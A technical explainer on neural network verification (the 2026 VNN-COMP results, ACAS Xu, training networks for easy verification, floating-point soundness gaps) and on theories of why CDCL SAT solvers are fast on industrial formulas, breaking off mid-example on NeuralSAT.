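The ACAS Xu benchmark has ten properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 queries. Ladner and colleagues report that queries in the original experiments took from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished.

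At the 2026 competition, each tool had 116 seconds per query. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and the newcomer Vibecheck, settled all 186 queries, finding that the property holds in 139 and is violated in 47. Six other tools settled at least 95%. One of the slowest queries took α,β-CROWN 12.9 seconds, excluding its 5.6-second start-up. PyRAT needed 13.1 seconds for the same query, Vibecheck 18.1, NeuralSAT 43 and nnenum 67, and the other eight tools failed to settle it.

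The improvement since 2017 reflects both better algorithms and faster machines. Graphics processors can't fully explain it, because nnenum settled 183 queries on a machine without one. Some tasks on these networks are still slow. For example, the proof-writing version of Marabou sometimes timed out after five hours.

### Rules and results of the 2026 competition

Researchers and companies propose the competition's benchmarks, which are sets of related queries. The proposer sets a time limit for each query, and the limits in one benchmark should add up to at most six hours. This explains the limit of 116 seconds, since 186 queries at 116 seconds each take just under six hours. The organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Each team chooses between machines with a graphics processor and one with 64 virtual processor cores.

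In VNN-COMP 2025, a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scores zero. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 15 times out of 16. Faster answers earn no extra points, because the organisers dropped the speed bonus a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

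The regular track consisted of the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, with 3,373 queries in total. The table covers nine of the 13 tools.

| Tool | ACAS Xu settled (of 186) | All settled (of 3,373) | Holds | Violated | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 186 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
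| NeuralSAT | 183 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| Bright | 179 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| NNV | 177 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 184 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 92 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| nnenum | 183 | 1,378 | 683 | 695 | 58 |

Vibecheck came second. Its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant that mostly ran Claude Opus 4.8.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, left 209 queries unsettled, or 6.2% of the track. That share depends on the mix of benchmarks. SafeNLP, a set of 1,080 queries about sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, makes up almost a third of the track, and α,β-CROWN settled every query in it. Without SafeNLP, the unsettled share is 9.1%.

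α,β-CROWN settled every query in 13 of the 24 benchmarks, and 190 of its 209 failures were in five image-classification benchmarks. It settled 390 of 391 queries in the six benchmarks whose networks have at most six inputs, even though some of these networks have millions of weights. This fits the theory, in which verification is easier when the number of inputs is fixed. But the number of inputs can't be the only factor, because α,β-CROWN had no failures on MalBeWare, a set of malware classifiers with about 4,000 inputs.

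### Why solvers visit so few cases

Marabou's average ACAS Xu proof has about 13,000 leaves, each representing one case. A complete search over just 14 neurons would produce 16,384 leaves, so the search behaved as if fewer than 14 of the network's 300 neurons mattered.

Part of the reduction comes from stable neurons, which the solver never has to split on. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) write in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 are unstable, will probably be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable.

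Bounds computed during the search reduce the work even more. Suppose 40 neurons are unstable and, after ten splits down one branch, the lower bound on the margin rises above zero. The solver then closes that branch without checking the 2³⁰ (about a billion) patterns that the other 30 neurons could have formed. Each split also tightens the bounds on later layers, so some neurons become stable without being split. For the 2025 competition, the α,β-CROWN team added a step that removes parts of a subproblem where no counterexample can lie and uses the result to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons. The team says in the report by Kaulen and colleagues that this reduced both problem size and running time by over 50% on queries about the stability of controllers.

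Attacks save time on violated queries. On ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN answered most violated queries in about 0.3 seconds but took at least 1.4 seconds on most queries that hold.

SuperSimple makes it possible to separate these effects, because every property it proves is one that needs no splitting.

| Benchmark | Violated: α,β-CROWN | Violated: SuperSimple | Holds: α,β-CROWN | Holds: SuperSimple | Left unsettled by α,β-CROWN |
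|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNLP | 662 | 662 | 418 | 161 | 0 |
| MalBeWare | 29 | 29 | 121 | 120 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 47 | 38 | 139 | 54 | 0 |
| CORA | 127 | 126 | 25 | 21 | 28 |
| TinyImageNet | 38 | 35 | 139 | 0 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33 | 33 | 127 | 0 | 40 |

Over the whole track, SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but proved only 27% as many properties. So most violated queries are easy, and branch and bound is useful mainly for queries that hold. The zeros in the last two rows exaggerate the contrast, because the proposers of those two benchmarks had removed the queries that CROWN can prove without splitting, and SuperSimple ran without a GPU on fairly large networks.

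### Training networks to be easy to verify

If unstable neurons slow verification down, networks trained to have fewer of them should be faster to verify. Xiao and colleagues tested this on classifiers of handwritten digits with two convolutional layers, one fully connected layer and about 4,800 ReLUs. They verified the networks with a mixed-integer linear programming solver, the fastest exact method they knew of.

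They began with adversarial training, which feeds the network attacked images during training. They then added a penalty on large weights and set the smallest weights to zero, because fewer non-zero weights make the linear programs smaller. Next they removed ReLUs that were almost always on or almost always off over the training images. Finally they added a loss term that rewards stability. For a neuron whose weighted sum lies between l and u, the term is

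−tanh(1 + l·u).

The product l·u is negative exactly when the neuron is unstable. With l = −2 and u = 2 the term is close to 1, and with l = 1 and u = 3 it is close to −1, so training pushes the two bounds toward the same sign. Gradient descent can use this term because it is smooth, but could not use a count of unstable neurons.

The table gives the results when each pixel may change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each row adds one step to the row above.

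| Training | Test accuracy | Images proved robust | Average solving time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 |
| + penalty on large weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22.0 |
| + smallest weights set to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 |
| + removal of rarely switching ReLUs | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 |
| + stability loss | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.49 |

In the first row, the verifier had an hour per image but proved robustness for only 19 of the first 100 images, on a network about as accurate as the others. The remaining rows cover all 10,000 test images, with a limit of two minutes each. The difference in accuracy is only half a percentage point between a network that is practically impossible to verify and one that takes half a second.

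To isolate the effect of stability, Xiao and colleagues trained two networks that differed only in the weight on the stability loss. The network with the larger weight had 16% as many unstable neurons and was verified 65 times faster, but was one percentage point less accurate. This is good evidence that unstable neurons make verification slow. It is also evidence that verification time grows far more slowly than 2ᵏ for k unstable neurons, because a solver that tried every activation pattern would become 64 times faster with just six fewer unstable neurons.

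The method works less well on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, verification became only 1.6 to 3.7 times faster. At the larger of the two radii, 8/255, the stability loss raised the share of images proved robust from 7.09% to 20.27%, but test accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%, and the share of images that withstood attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78%.

Larger networks are also harder to verify. On digits with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, a larger network resisted attack on 93.25% of images, but the verifier proved robustness for only 59.60% of the 1,000 it tried. For the smaller network, the figures were 92.05% and 80.68%. The larger network's robustness was therefore unknown for about a third of the images.

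### Timeouts on certifiably trained classifiers

Training methods have improved since 2018. In certified training, the training loss now includes bounds like those a verifier computes, so the network is trained to be verifiable as well as accurate. Networks trained this way should be close to the best case for a verifier.

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six such image classifiers with a current method and ran α,β-CROWN on each for all 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (5%) timed out, and these took almost 35 days of computing.

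| Images and radius | Network | Test accuracy | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

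Even five percent can be enough to hide which of two networks is more robust. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the standard network is robust on 72.6% of images if all of its timed-out queries hold, and on 66.0% if none do. For the wide network, the range is 60.3% to 74.6%. These ranges overlap, so the results don't show which network is more robust. The wide network's lower bound is almost six points below the standard network's, but timeouts could account for the whole difference.

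On CIFAR-10, the larger radius produced far fewer timeouts than the smaller one. This is probably because training for a large radius forces the network to keep its bounds tight, which makes proofs easy but lowers accuracy (57% instead of 84%). If so, hard queries arise when developers relax that constraint to make the network more accurate. Kaulen calls complete verification "a major computational bottleneck" for further progress in this field.

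He turned 60 of these queries into a competition benchmark, choosing ten per network: two that α,β-CROWN had settled within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took longer and three that timed out. At the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 and Vibecheck settled 33. A query that is hard for one solver can be easy for another. Vibecheck found a counterexample in 4.2 seconds for one query that α,β-CROWN failed to settle.

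### How the choice of benchmarks affects the results

Proposers pick the competition's queries rather than drawing them at random from the queries that people need answered. Their choices make some results better and others worse than they would be on a random sample.

Some design choices make the benchmarks harder. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude every query that CROWN could prove without splitting and keep a small proportion of violated ones, about 18%. A power-grid benchmark uses input changes whose size was adjusted until a simple attack no longer found counterexamples. ReluSplitter rewrites existing networks to make them harder to verify, and SoundnessBench contains counterexamples designed to be hard for attacks to find.

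Other choices make the benchmarks feasible, and these are easier to overlook because nobody lists the queries that were never posed:

- The object-detection benchmark replaces most of the original detector, YOLOv2, with a much smaller network.
- CIFAR-100 keeps two of the four networks from the 2022 competition, and the vision transformers are unusually shallow and narrow.
- A benchmark on indoor robots lets the camera move by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by 0.00025 degrees.
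- For systems software, the proposers found the original applications too complicated to verify and trained simpler networks in their place.

The six-hour cap has a similar effect. It limits SafeNLP to 20 seconds per query and restricts how many of the larger lattice networks enter the competition. A query that would take a day to solve is either left out or certain to time out.

The participants also know most of the benchmarks in advance, and many teams tune their tools to each one. The organisers have suggested reducing tuning in future competitions. NeuralSAT's developers stress that their tool runs without any, which suggests that this is unusual. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, including five with queries that its tool could not settle, so it does not seem to have chosen easy ones. Still, someone who runs the same tool on a new network should expect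 worse results than the table shows.

For these reasons, the 6.2% figure applies only to the 3,373 queries it was measured on. The timeout rate on the six certifiably trained classifiers is a better guide to other queries, since Kaulen posed one query for every test image and excluded none. But those networks were trained to be provable. For networks trained without that aim, the closest figure is the 19% that Xiao and colleagues proved within an hour each, and solvers have improved a lot since then.

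### Proofs about real numbers, networks in floating point

The organisers checked every reported counterexample with one fixed version of the software that runs the network. They did not check "holds" answers this way, and accepted them unless another tool produced a valid counterexample.

SobolBox shows how much the scoring relies on trust. It samples the network's outputs and answers "holds" if they stay clear of a violation, a method its developer describes as high-confidence but unsound. It earned full marks on a benchmark of controllers for taxiing aircraft, where 59 of its 60 answers were "holds" answers based on sampling. All 59 agreed with the answers of tools that compute proofs, but SobolBox had proved none of them. On another benchmark it lost points for two wrong answers.

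A correct proof about a network in real arithmetic may not apply to the deployed network, which uses floating-point numbers with a limited number of digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) argues that the two networks are different functions and that an attacker can exploit the difference.

In real arithmetic 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, but in single precision it equals 0, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. The same error occurs in double precision with larger numbers, where 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can equal 0. The order of operations also matters, since 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors often add numbers in an order that changes from run to run, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

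An attacker can use such a sum to activate a neuron only when the network runs in floating point. Suppose a network computes s = 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, and a harmful signal h must pass through the neuron ReLU(h − Ms), where M is larger than any possible value of h. In real arithmetic s is 1, so the neuron is off for every input, and a verifier that analyses the network in real arithmetic correctly concludes that the neuron is stable. On a single-precision machine s is 0 and the signal passes.

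Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or order of operations of the machine running them and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Two attacks from 2021 worked differently. Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors inside the solver that a verifier relies on, and Jia and Rinard exploited cases where the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would stop the attack on the solver but not the one by Szász and colleagues.

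The theoretical part of their paper uses the simplest possible function, a sum of constants. Interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, always encloses the exact sum. It also encloses the floating-point result if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order as the deployed machine. But if the machine may use any order, then for some inputs and orders the computed interval misses a value the machine can produce. To cover such a machine, a verifier must account for every order or find one whose interval covers the results of all the others, and Szász and colleagues argue that this is considerably harder computationally.

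How much this matters depends on who made the network. A network contains a hidden switch only if an attacker built one in, which requires some knowledge of the target machine. In a network from a trusted source, rounding normally shifts the outputs by tiny amounts, which can overturn a verdict only when the margin is about as small. Developers who need more certainty can fix the order of operations and verify for that order, or run the network in fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit that a verifier can include in its bounds.

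## Why are SAT solvers fast on many industrial formulas?

SAT solvers show the same gap between theory and practice as neural network verifiers, and researchers have tried to explain it since the 1990s. Engineers widely use SAT solvers to check hardware and software, and researchers call the formulas from this work industrial. Vardi (2010) wrote that solvers routinely handled formulas with over a million variables, but that none could handle certain artificial formulas with a few hundred. *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (Li, Chung and colleagues, 2021) reports that solvers now easily settle industrial formulas with tens of millions of variables.

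### A CDCL run on seven clauses

The solvers that do best on industrial formulas use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). They guess the values of variables one at a time. After each guess they apply unit propagation, the rule that if all but one of a clause's literals are false, the last one must be true.

Take a formula with six variables and these clauses:

1. ¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ d
2. ¬d ∨ e
3. ¬a ∨ ¬d ∨ ¬e
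4. c ∨ f
5. ¬a ∨ c ∨ ¬f
6. a ∨ b
7. a ∨ ¬b

The solver sets a to true as a guess. No clause is left with only one literal that could make it true, so the solver also sets b and then c to true as guesses. Now clause 1 forces d to be true, and clause 2 forces e to be true. All three literals of clause 3 are then false, which is a conflict.

An older kind of solver would just flip its latest guess, c. A CDCL solver first finds the cause of the conflict. Under clause 3, a, d and e can't all be true, and clause 2 makes e true whenever d is true, so a and d can't both be true. The solver adds this to the formula as a new clause, ¬a ∨ ¬d. The step that combines the two clauses is called resolution. It derives (w ∨ u) from (v ∨ w) and (¬v ∨ u).

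The new clause doesn't mention b or c, so the solver jumps back to the point where it had guessed only a. There the new clause forces d to be false, clause 1 forces c to be false, clause 4 forces f to be true, and clause 5 fails. Tracing this second conflict back gives the one-literal clause ¬a. So a must be false, clause 6 forces b to be true, and clause 7 fails. No guesses remain to undo, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

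The older solver would have hit the same two conflicts again with b set to false, although neither involves b. With 30 variables like b between a and c, it would hit them about a billion times.

CDCL solvers also restart now and then, dropping all their guesses but keeping the learned clauses. *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues, 2017) compared restart policies on 2,145 formulas from a software-testing tool. The solver averaged 6.1 seconds when it restarted after every conflict, 8.6 seconds with its usual schedule and 18.1 seconds without restarts.

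### CDCL can't beat the shortest resolution proof

The run above contains a six-step resolution proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. Clauses 2 and 3 give ¬a ∨ ¬d. Clauses 4 and 5 give ¬a ∨ c, which combines with clause 1 to give ¬a ∨ d. Combining ¬a ∨ d with ¬a ∨ ¬d gives ¬a. Clauses 6 and 7 give a, which combines with ¬a to give a contradiction.

In this way, every CDCL run on an unsatisfiable formula contains a resolution proof. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (Mull, Fremont and Seshia, 2016) explains that the length of the shortest resolution proof therefore sets a lower limit on the running time, up to a polynomial factor. This limit holds whatever rules the solver uses to choose guesses or time restarts.

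With the right guesses and restarts, CDCL can reproduce any resolution proof with at most polynomial overhead, so it is about as strong as resolution. But a solver has to find those guesses. Atserias's *Proof Complexity and Its Relations to SAT-Solving* covers a proof that finding short resolution proofs is NP-hard, so a solver may take a long time even on a formula that has a short proof.

The classic example of a formula without a short resolution proof encodes the pigeonhole principle, which says that n + 1 pigeons can't fit into n holes if each hole holds only one. With 11 pigeons and 10 holes, the formula has 110 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. Eleven clauses put each pigeon in some hole, and 550 more keep any two pigeons from sharing one. People see at once, by counting, that this is impossible. Resolution combines two clauses at a time and has no shortcut for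 counting, and Haken proved in 1985 that its proofs of this principle grow exponentially with n.

The difficulty comes from the proof system. A solver that stores the constraints for 11 pigeons and 10 holes as linear inequalities ("each pigeon takes at least one hole" and "each hole has at most one pigeon") can add them up to get the contradiction 11 ≤ 10. Nordstrom (2015) notes that some solvers do include this kind of reasoning.

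Proof length limits solvers only on unsatisfiable formulas. A satisfiable formula has a short certificate, its satisfying assignment, but researchers conjecture that for some formulas no feasible search finds one. Buss (2018) gives examples in *(Un)Reasonable (In)Effectiveness*, including a formula whose satisfying assignment would invert a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

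### Random 3-SAT and the difficulty peak

A random 3-SAT formula consists of m clauses, each with three of the n variables chosen at random and negated at random. Whether it is satisfiable depends mostly on the ratio m/n, with almost every formula satisfiable at low ratios and almost none at high ones. For large n the change is abrupt, at a ratio that experiments and statistical physics calculations put near 4.27. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (Ansótegui, Bonet and colleagues, 2016) uses 4.25, at which each variable occurs in about 12.75 clauses.

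A simple count gives a rough estimate of the ratio at which random formulas change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable. A given truth assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ satisfying assignments on average. This average drops below 1 when m/n passes 5.19, so above that ratio most large formulas are unsatisfiable. The true threshold is lower than this estimate because a few formulas with enormous numbers of satisfying assignments raise the average. At a ratio of 4.27 and n = 300, the average is about 10¹⁶, although roughly half the formulas have no satisfying assignment.

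Formulas near the threshold are also the hardest, as Cheeseman and others observed in 1991. Far below it, formulas have so many satisfying assignments that a solver soon finds one. Far above it, wrong guesses lead to conflicts early. Near the threshold, a solver can set many variables before it reaches a conflict. Zulkoski and colleagues took the random formulas for their experiments from the 2007 and 2009 SAT competitions because newer ones were too hard for CDCL solvers.

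Unsatisfiable random formulas are also hard in theory above the peak. At any fixed ratio of clauses to variables, the length of the shortest resolution proof almost always grows exponentially with n, though more slowly when the ratio is higher. CDCL is therefore slow on typical formulas of this kind, not only on rare, specially built ones.

The leading explanation for why many industrial formulas are easy is that, unlike random ones, they have some structure that solvers exploit. The ratio of clauses to variables can't explain why they are easy, since easy and hard formulas can have the same ratio. Researchers have proposed several ways of measuring the structure.

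### Backdoors

A strong backdoor is a set of variables such that, whatever values they take, unit propagation settles the rest of the formula. In the seven-clause example, a and c form one. If a is false, clauses 6 and 7 conflict. If a is true, both values of c lead to a conflict. A solver can therefore check four cases instead of all 64 assignments of the six variables. In general, a solver given a strong backdoor of k variables needs to check at most 2ᵏ cases.

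A weak backdoor is a set of variables with at least one choice of values that lets unit propagation find a satisfying assignment. According to earlier work cited by Zulkoski and colleagues, many satisfiable industrial formulas have weak backdoors containing only about 1% of the variables. In a formula with a million variables, such a backdoor has 10,000 variables, and its 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible assignments give no useful limit on running time. A weak backdoor also helps only if the solver guesses the right values for it.

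Zulkoski and colleagues proposed a kind of backdoor closer to what solvers do. It is a set of variables such that a solver can solve the formula by guessing only those variables, if it may also learn clauses and restart. For some formulas with N variables, about log N variables are enough with restarts, but without restarts the number needed is proportional to N, at least for a solver that can't jump back several guesses at once.

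They then estimated the sizes of these sets on formulas from SAT competitions. The estimates averaged 35% of the variables on industrial formulas, 58% on crafted ones (mostly encodings of mathematical puzzles and principles) and 64% on random ones. These are upper bounds, so the smallest sets may be much smaller. The estimation also finished on only 420 of 1,238 industrial formulas, and Zulkoski and colleagues considered it infeasible to get any useful bound on strong backdoors.

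### Treewidth

Treewidth measures how close a graph is to being a tree. To apply it to a formula, researchers draw a node for each variable and connect two nodes if their variables share a clause. They then cover the graph with overlapping groups of variables, arranged in a tree, so that every connected pair lies in some group and the groups containing any one variable are connected in the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, when the groups are chosen to make that size as small as possible.

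The example formula has treewidth 2, as shown by arranging its variables in a row of groups {a, d, e}, {a, c, d}, {a, c, f} and {a, b}. Once a and c have values, the part of the formula with d and e no longer affects the part with f. An algorithm can therefore go through the groups in order, recording which assignments are still possible for each. With treewidth w, this takes time about 2ʷ multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the formula.

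This guarantee doesn't apply to CDCL, which doesn't use such a tree. It would also be of little use on many industrial formulas. Zulkoski and colleagues found an average upper bound on treewidth of 32% of the number of variables, which is 32,000 for a formula with 100,000 variables. Li and colleagues cite work by Mateescu that found easy industrial formulas with large treewidth, so small treewidth can't explain why solvers are fast on those.

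### Community structure

Software and hardware consist of modules that interact only in a few places, so the formulas that describe them might also split into loosely connected parts. Researchers call these parts communities and use modularity to measure how clearly they are separated. For a given split, each community contributes the fraction of all edges that lie inside it, minus the fraction expected if the edges were random. The expected fraction is the square of the community's share of all edge endpoints. The modularity of the graph is the highest total that any split achieves.

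For example, two triangles joined by one edge have seven edges. Each triangle contains 3/7 of the edges and half of the edge endpoints, so splitting the graph into the two triangles gives a modularity of 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), about 0.36.

Ansótegui and colleagues measured modularity on formulas from the 2013 SAT competition. Most industrial families scored around 0.8, and formulas for checking IBM hardware designs scored 0.97. Values above 0.7 are rare in other real networks. Random 3-SAT formulas at the satisfiability threshold scored between 0.15 and 0.19.

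Solvers don't seem to work through such a formula one community at a time. On one hardware formula with 35 communities, the solver kept over 500,000 learned clauses, which tended to connect variables from different communities. When Ansótegui and colleagues added the learned clauses of up to 50 literals to the formula, the communities merged into 24.

### Do these measures predict running time?

Zulkoski and colleagues fitted models that predict the logarithm of solving time from measures of structure. The table gives adjusted R², roughly the share of the variation in that logarithm that each model accounts for. "Software testing" means formulas that all come from one testing tool.

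| Measures in the model | Industrial | Crafted | Software testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables, clauses and their ratio | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| Variables, clauses and communities | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Variables, clauses and treewidth | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Variables, clauses and backdoors (with learning and restarts) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Best mix of five measures | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

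The rows cover different sets of formulas because some measures took too long to compute, so small differences between rows mean little. But even the best combination of measures leaves about 70% of the variation on industrial formulas unexplained. The software-testing formulas look much more predictable, but almost all of that predictability comes from formula size.

Newsham and colleagues had earlier found a much stronger link between communities and running time, but they pooled industrial, crafted and random formulas, while Zulkoski and colleagues kept them separate. This may explain a good part of the difference, since a model can do well on a mixed pool just by separating industrial formulas from random ones.

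### Hard formulas with clear communities

Mull and colleagues showed that high modularity doesn't make a formula easy. They take any 3-SAT formula, add a new variable x, and add the clause x ∨ y ∨ z for every pair of old variables y and z. Setting x to true satisfies all the new clauses, so satisfiability doesn't change, but every variable now shares a clause with every other. They then make ten copies of the result, each with its own variables. The copies are communities with no edges between them, so the modularity is at least 0.9. The ten copies together are satisfiable exactly when the original formula is, so SAT is still NP-hard for formulas with high modularity.

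That formula is artificial, so they also studied a random model that Giráldez-Cru and Levy designed to resemble industrial formulas. The model divides n variables into c equal communities. With probability p, all the variables in a clause come from the same community. Otherwise, each comes from a different community. The expected modularity is at least p − 1/c.

Mull and colleagues proved that unsatisfiable formulas from this model almost always need exponentially long resolution proofs if the number of clauses is proportional to n and c grows more slowly than n^(1/10). They treat such a formula as a selection of clauses from a larger, ordinary random formula. Random formulas have long proofs because no small set of variables contains many of their clauses. This remains true when clauses are removed, so it holds for the selection too.

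The limit on c is strict. For a million variables, n^(1/10) is about 4, but the industrial families that Ansótegui and colleagues measured averaged between about 10 and 80 communities. If the communities are tiny, the theorem is false, because some community is likely to be unsatisfiable by itself and have a short proof.

Mull and colleagues therefore ran the solver MiniSat on formulas with more communities. The running time still grew exponentially with the size of the communities, but the total size of the formula mattered far less. With communities of about 270 variables, a formula with 165,000 variables took only about three times as long as one with 3,000.

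Communities can speed up solving a lot without making a problem solvable in polynomial time. Mull and colleagues point out that they might reduce the time from 2^(√n) to 2^(n^(1/4)). At n = 10,000, that would cut 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which no computer can do, to 1,024.

### Communities within communities

Li and colleagues tried to fix the idea by dividing the graph into communities, then dividing each community in the same way until no further split raises the modularity. They describe the resulting tree by measures such as the size of the smallest communities, the number of parts at each split and the number of edges between parts.

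These measures, together with the clause-to-variable ratio and a few other properties, predicted the logarithm of the solving time with an R² of 0.83. Separate models for each type of formula reached an R² of 0.81 on random formulas and 0.74 on verification formulas, but only 0.48 on cryptographic ones. The overall accuracy therefore can't come only from telling the types apart.

Comparing the 0.83 with the 0.29 from 2017 overstates the improvement. Li and colleagues left out every formula that the solver did not finish within 5,000 seconds, which removes the hardest cases. They also generated some of the verification formulas by checking the same systems over more and more steps, so the test formulas may closely resemble the ones used to fit the model.

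Their controlled experiments are better evidence that the measures matter. They built formulas from the bottom up and changed one measure at a time. Increasing the size of the smallest communities from 15 to 20 variables raised the solving time from 5 to over 5,000 seconds.

They also proved that formulas with few edges between the parts at every level can't contain a large expander, which is a graph where every group of up to half the nodes has many edges to the rest. All known lower bounds on resolution proofs use some form of expansion, so the usual arguments for hardness don't apply to these formulas. This doesn't prove that the formulas are easy.

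Li and colleagues also constructed formulas that score well on several of these measures but still need proofs of more than polynomial length. They hide a small expander inside a large, easy formula. Suppose the hard part has (log₂ n)² variables, which is about 400 when n is a million. If its shortest proof has 2^((log₂ n)²) = n^(log₂ n) steps, the proof length grows faster than any polynomial in n. Yet 400 variables in a million barely change any measure of the whole formula, so any explanation based on such measures can overlook a small hard part.

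### How much is explained?

Theory explains the failures of SAT solvers better than their successes. CDCL is provably slow on pigeonhole formulas and unsatisfiable random formulas. For industrial formulas, Li and colleagues conclude that no proposed measure both predicts running times well on most of them and gives a proven upper bound on those times. Eleven years earlier, Vardi had written that "we have no good theory to explain this phenomenon", and added in a later column that worst-case analysis "sheds very little light" on real-life instances.

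When a CDCL solver quickly proves that an industrial formula is unsatisfiable, the formula must have a short resolution proof. An explanation of this speed must cover why so many industrial formulas have short proofs, and why solvers find them with simple guessing rules even though finding short proofs is NP-hard in general. The measures above mainly address why short proofs exist.

Cryptographic formulas are a good test for any explanation. They come from real applications, and many have clear communities, with a modularity of 0.95 for a family based on the DES cipher. But CDCL solvers struggle with the cryptographic formulas studied by Li and colleagues, who write that neither their experiments nor earlier ones make clear why. Part of the reason is surely that designers choose cryptographic functions to resist this kind of search, but none of the measures captures those design choices.

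Industrial formulas may also be harder than they seem. Ansótegui and colleagues mention that the competitions include some industrial formulas that no solver could solve. Mull and colleagues raise the possibility that running times on industrial formulas do grow exponentially, but that this growth starts at larger sizes. They suggest testing this on families of industrial formulas of increasing size.

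## Do the reasons for SAT solvers' success hold for neural networks?

Developers of verifiers hoped early on to borrow clause learning from SAT solvers. Katz and colleagues ended their 2017 paper on Reluplex with a plan to add conflict analysis, so that the solver would split less often. Researchers have since built clause learning into verifiers, with moderate gains, but nobody has found structure in networks that matches the structure SAT solvers exploit.

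### Structure in formulas and in networks

Most measures of a formula's structure start from a graph that connects variables sharing a clause. The same kind of graph for a network connects neurons that appear in the same weighted sum. In a dense layer, each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer, so two neighbouring hidden layers of an ACAS Xu network, with 50 neurons each, form a block of 100 nodes that are all connected to each other. This gives the graph a treewidth of 99, about a third of its 310 nodes (counting inputs and outputs). Grouping the layers in pairs gives a modularity of about 0.4, compared with about 0.8 for most families of industrial formulas and under 0.2 for random 3-SAT formulas near the threshold.

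These figures depend only on the network's shape, so they can't explain verification times. All 45 ACAS Xu networks have the same graph, and so does an untrained network of that shape. Yet Xiao and colleagues made networks much faster to verify by rewarding stable neurons more strongly in training. A useful measure would have to depend on the weights and the input box, as the number of unstable neurons does.

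Convolutional layers are sparser. A 5-by-5 filter in the first layer reads only 75 of the 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 colour image at a time. Distant parts of the image don't interact in the first layers, which makes these networks look more like industrial formulas. But many of them end in fully connected layers, which combine information from the whole image.

No published study appears to have measured backdoors, treewidth or modularity on a collection of verification queries, as Zulkoski and colleagues did for SAT formulas. Of the three, backdoors would carry over most naturally to neural networks. A backdoor would be a set of neurons such that, once the solver has fixed their states, bound propagation settles the query.

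Theorists have studied network width as a structural parameter. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* proves that verification takes polynomial time with one neuron per layer. Such a network passes a single number from layer to layer, and each ReLU adds at most one bend to the function it computes, so the function has few pieces. But this helps only with extremely narrow networks, since the problem is already NP-complete with four neurons per layer.

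### How NeuralSAT learns clauses

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, describe NeuralSAT, a verifier built like an SMT solver. It gives each neuron a Boolean variable that is true when the neuron is on. It guesses the state of one neuron, applies unit propagation to its clauses, and uses linear programming and bound propagation to check whether a counterexample could still exist. If the bounds show that other neurons have become stable, NeuralSAT sets their variables without guessing. If no counterexample can exist, it traces the conflict back to the guesses that caused it, learns a clause and jumps back, as a CDCL solver does.

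Their example has two neurons and an output:

p = ReLU(1 − 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂), q = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = q − p − 1.

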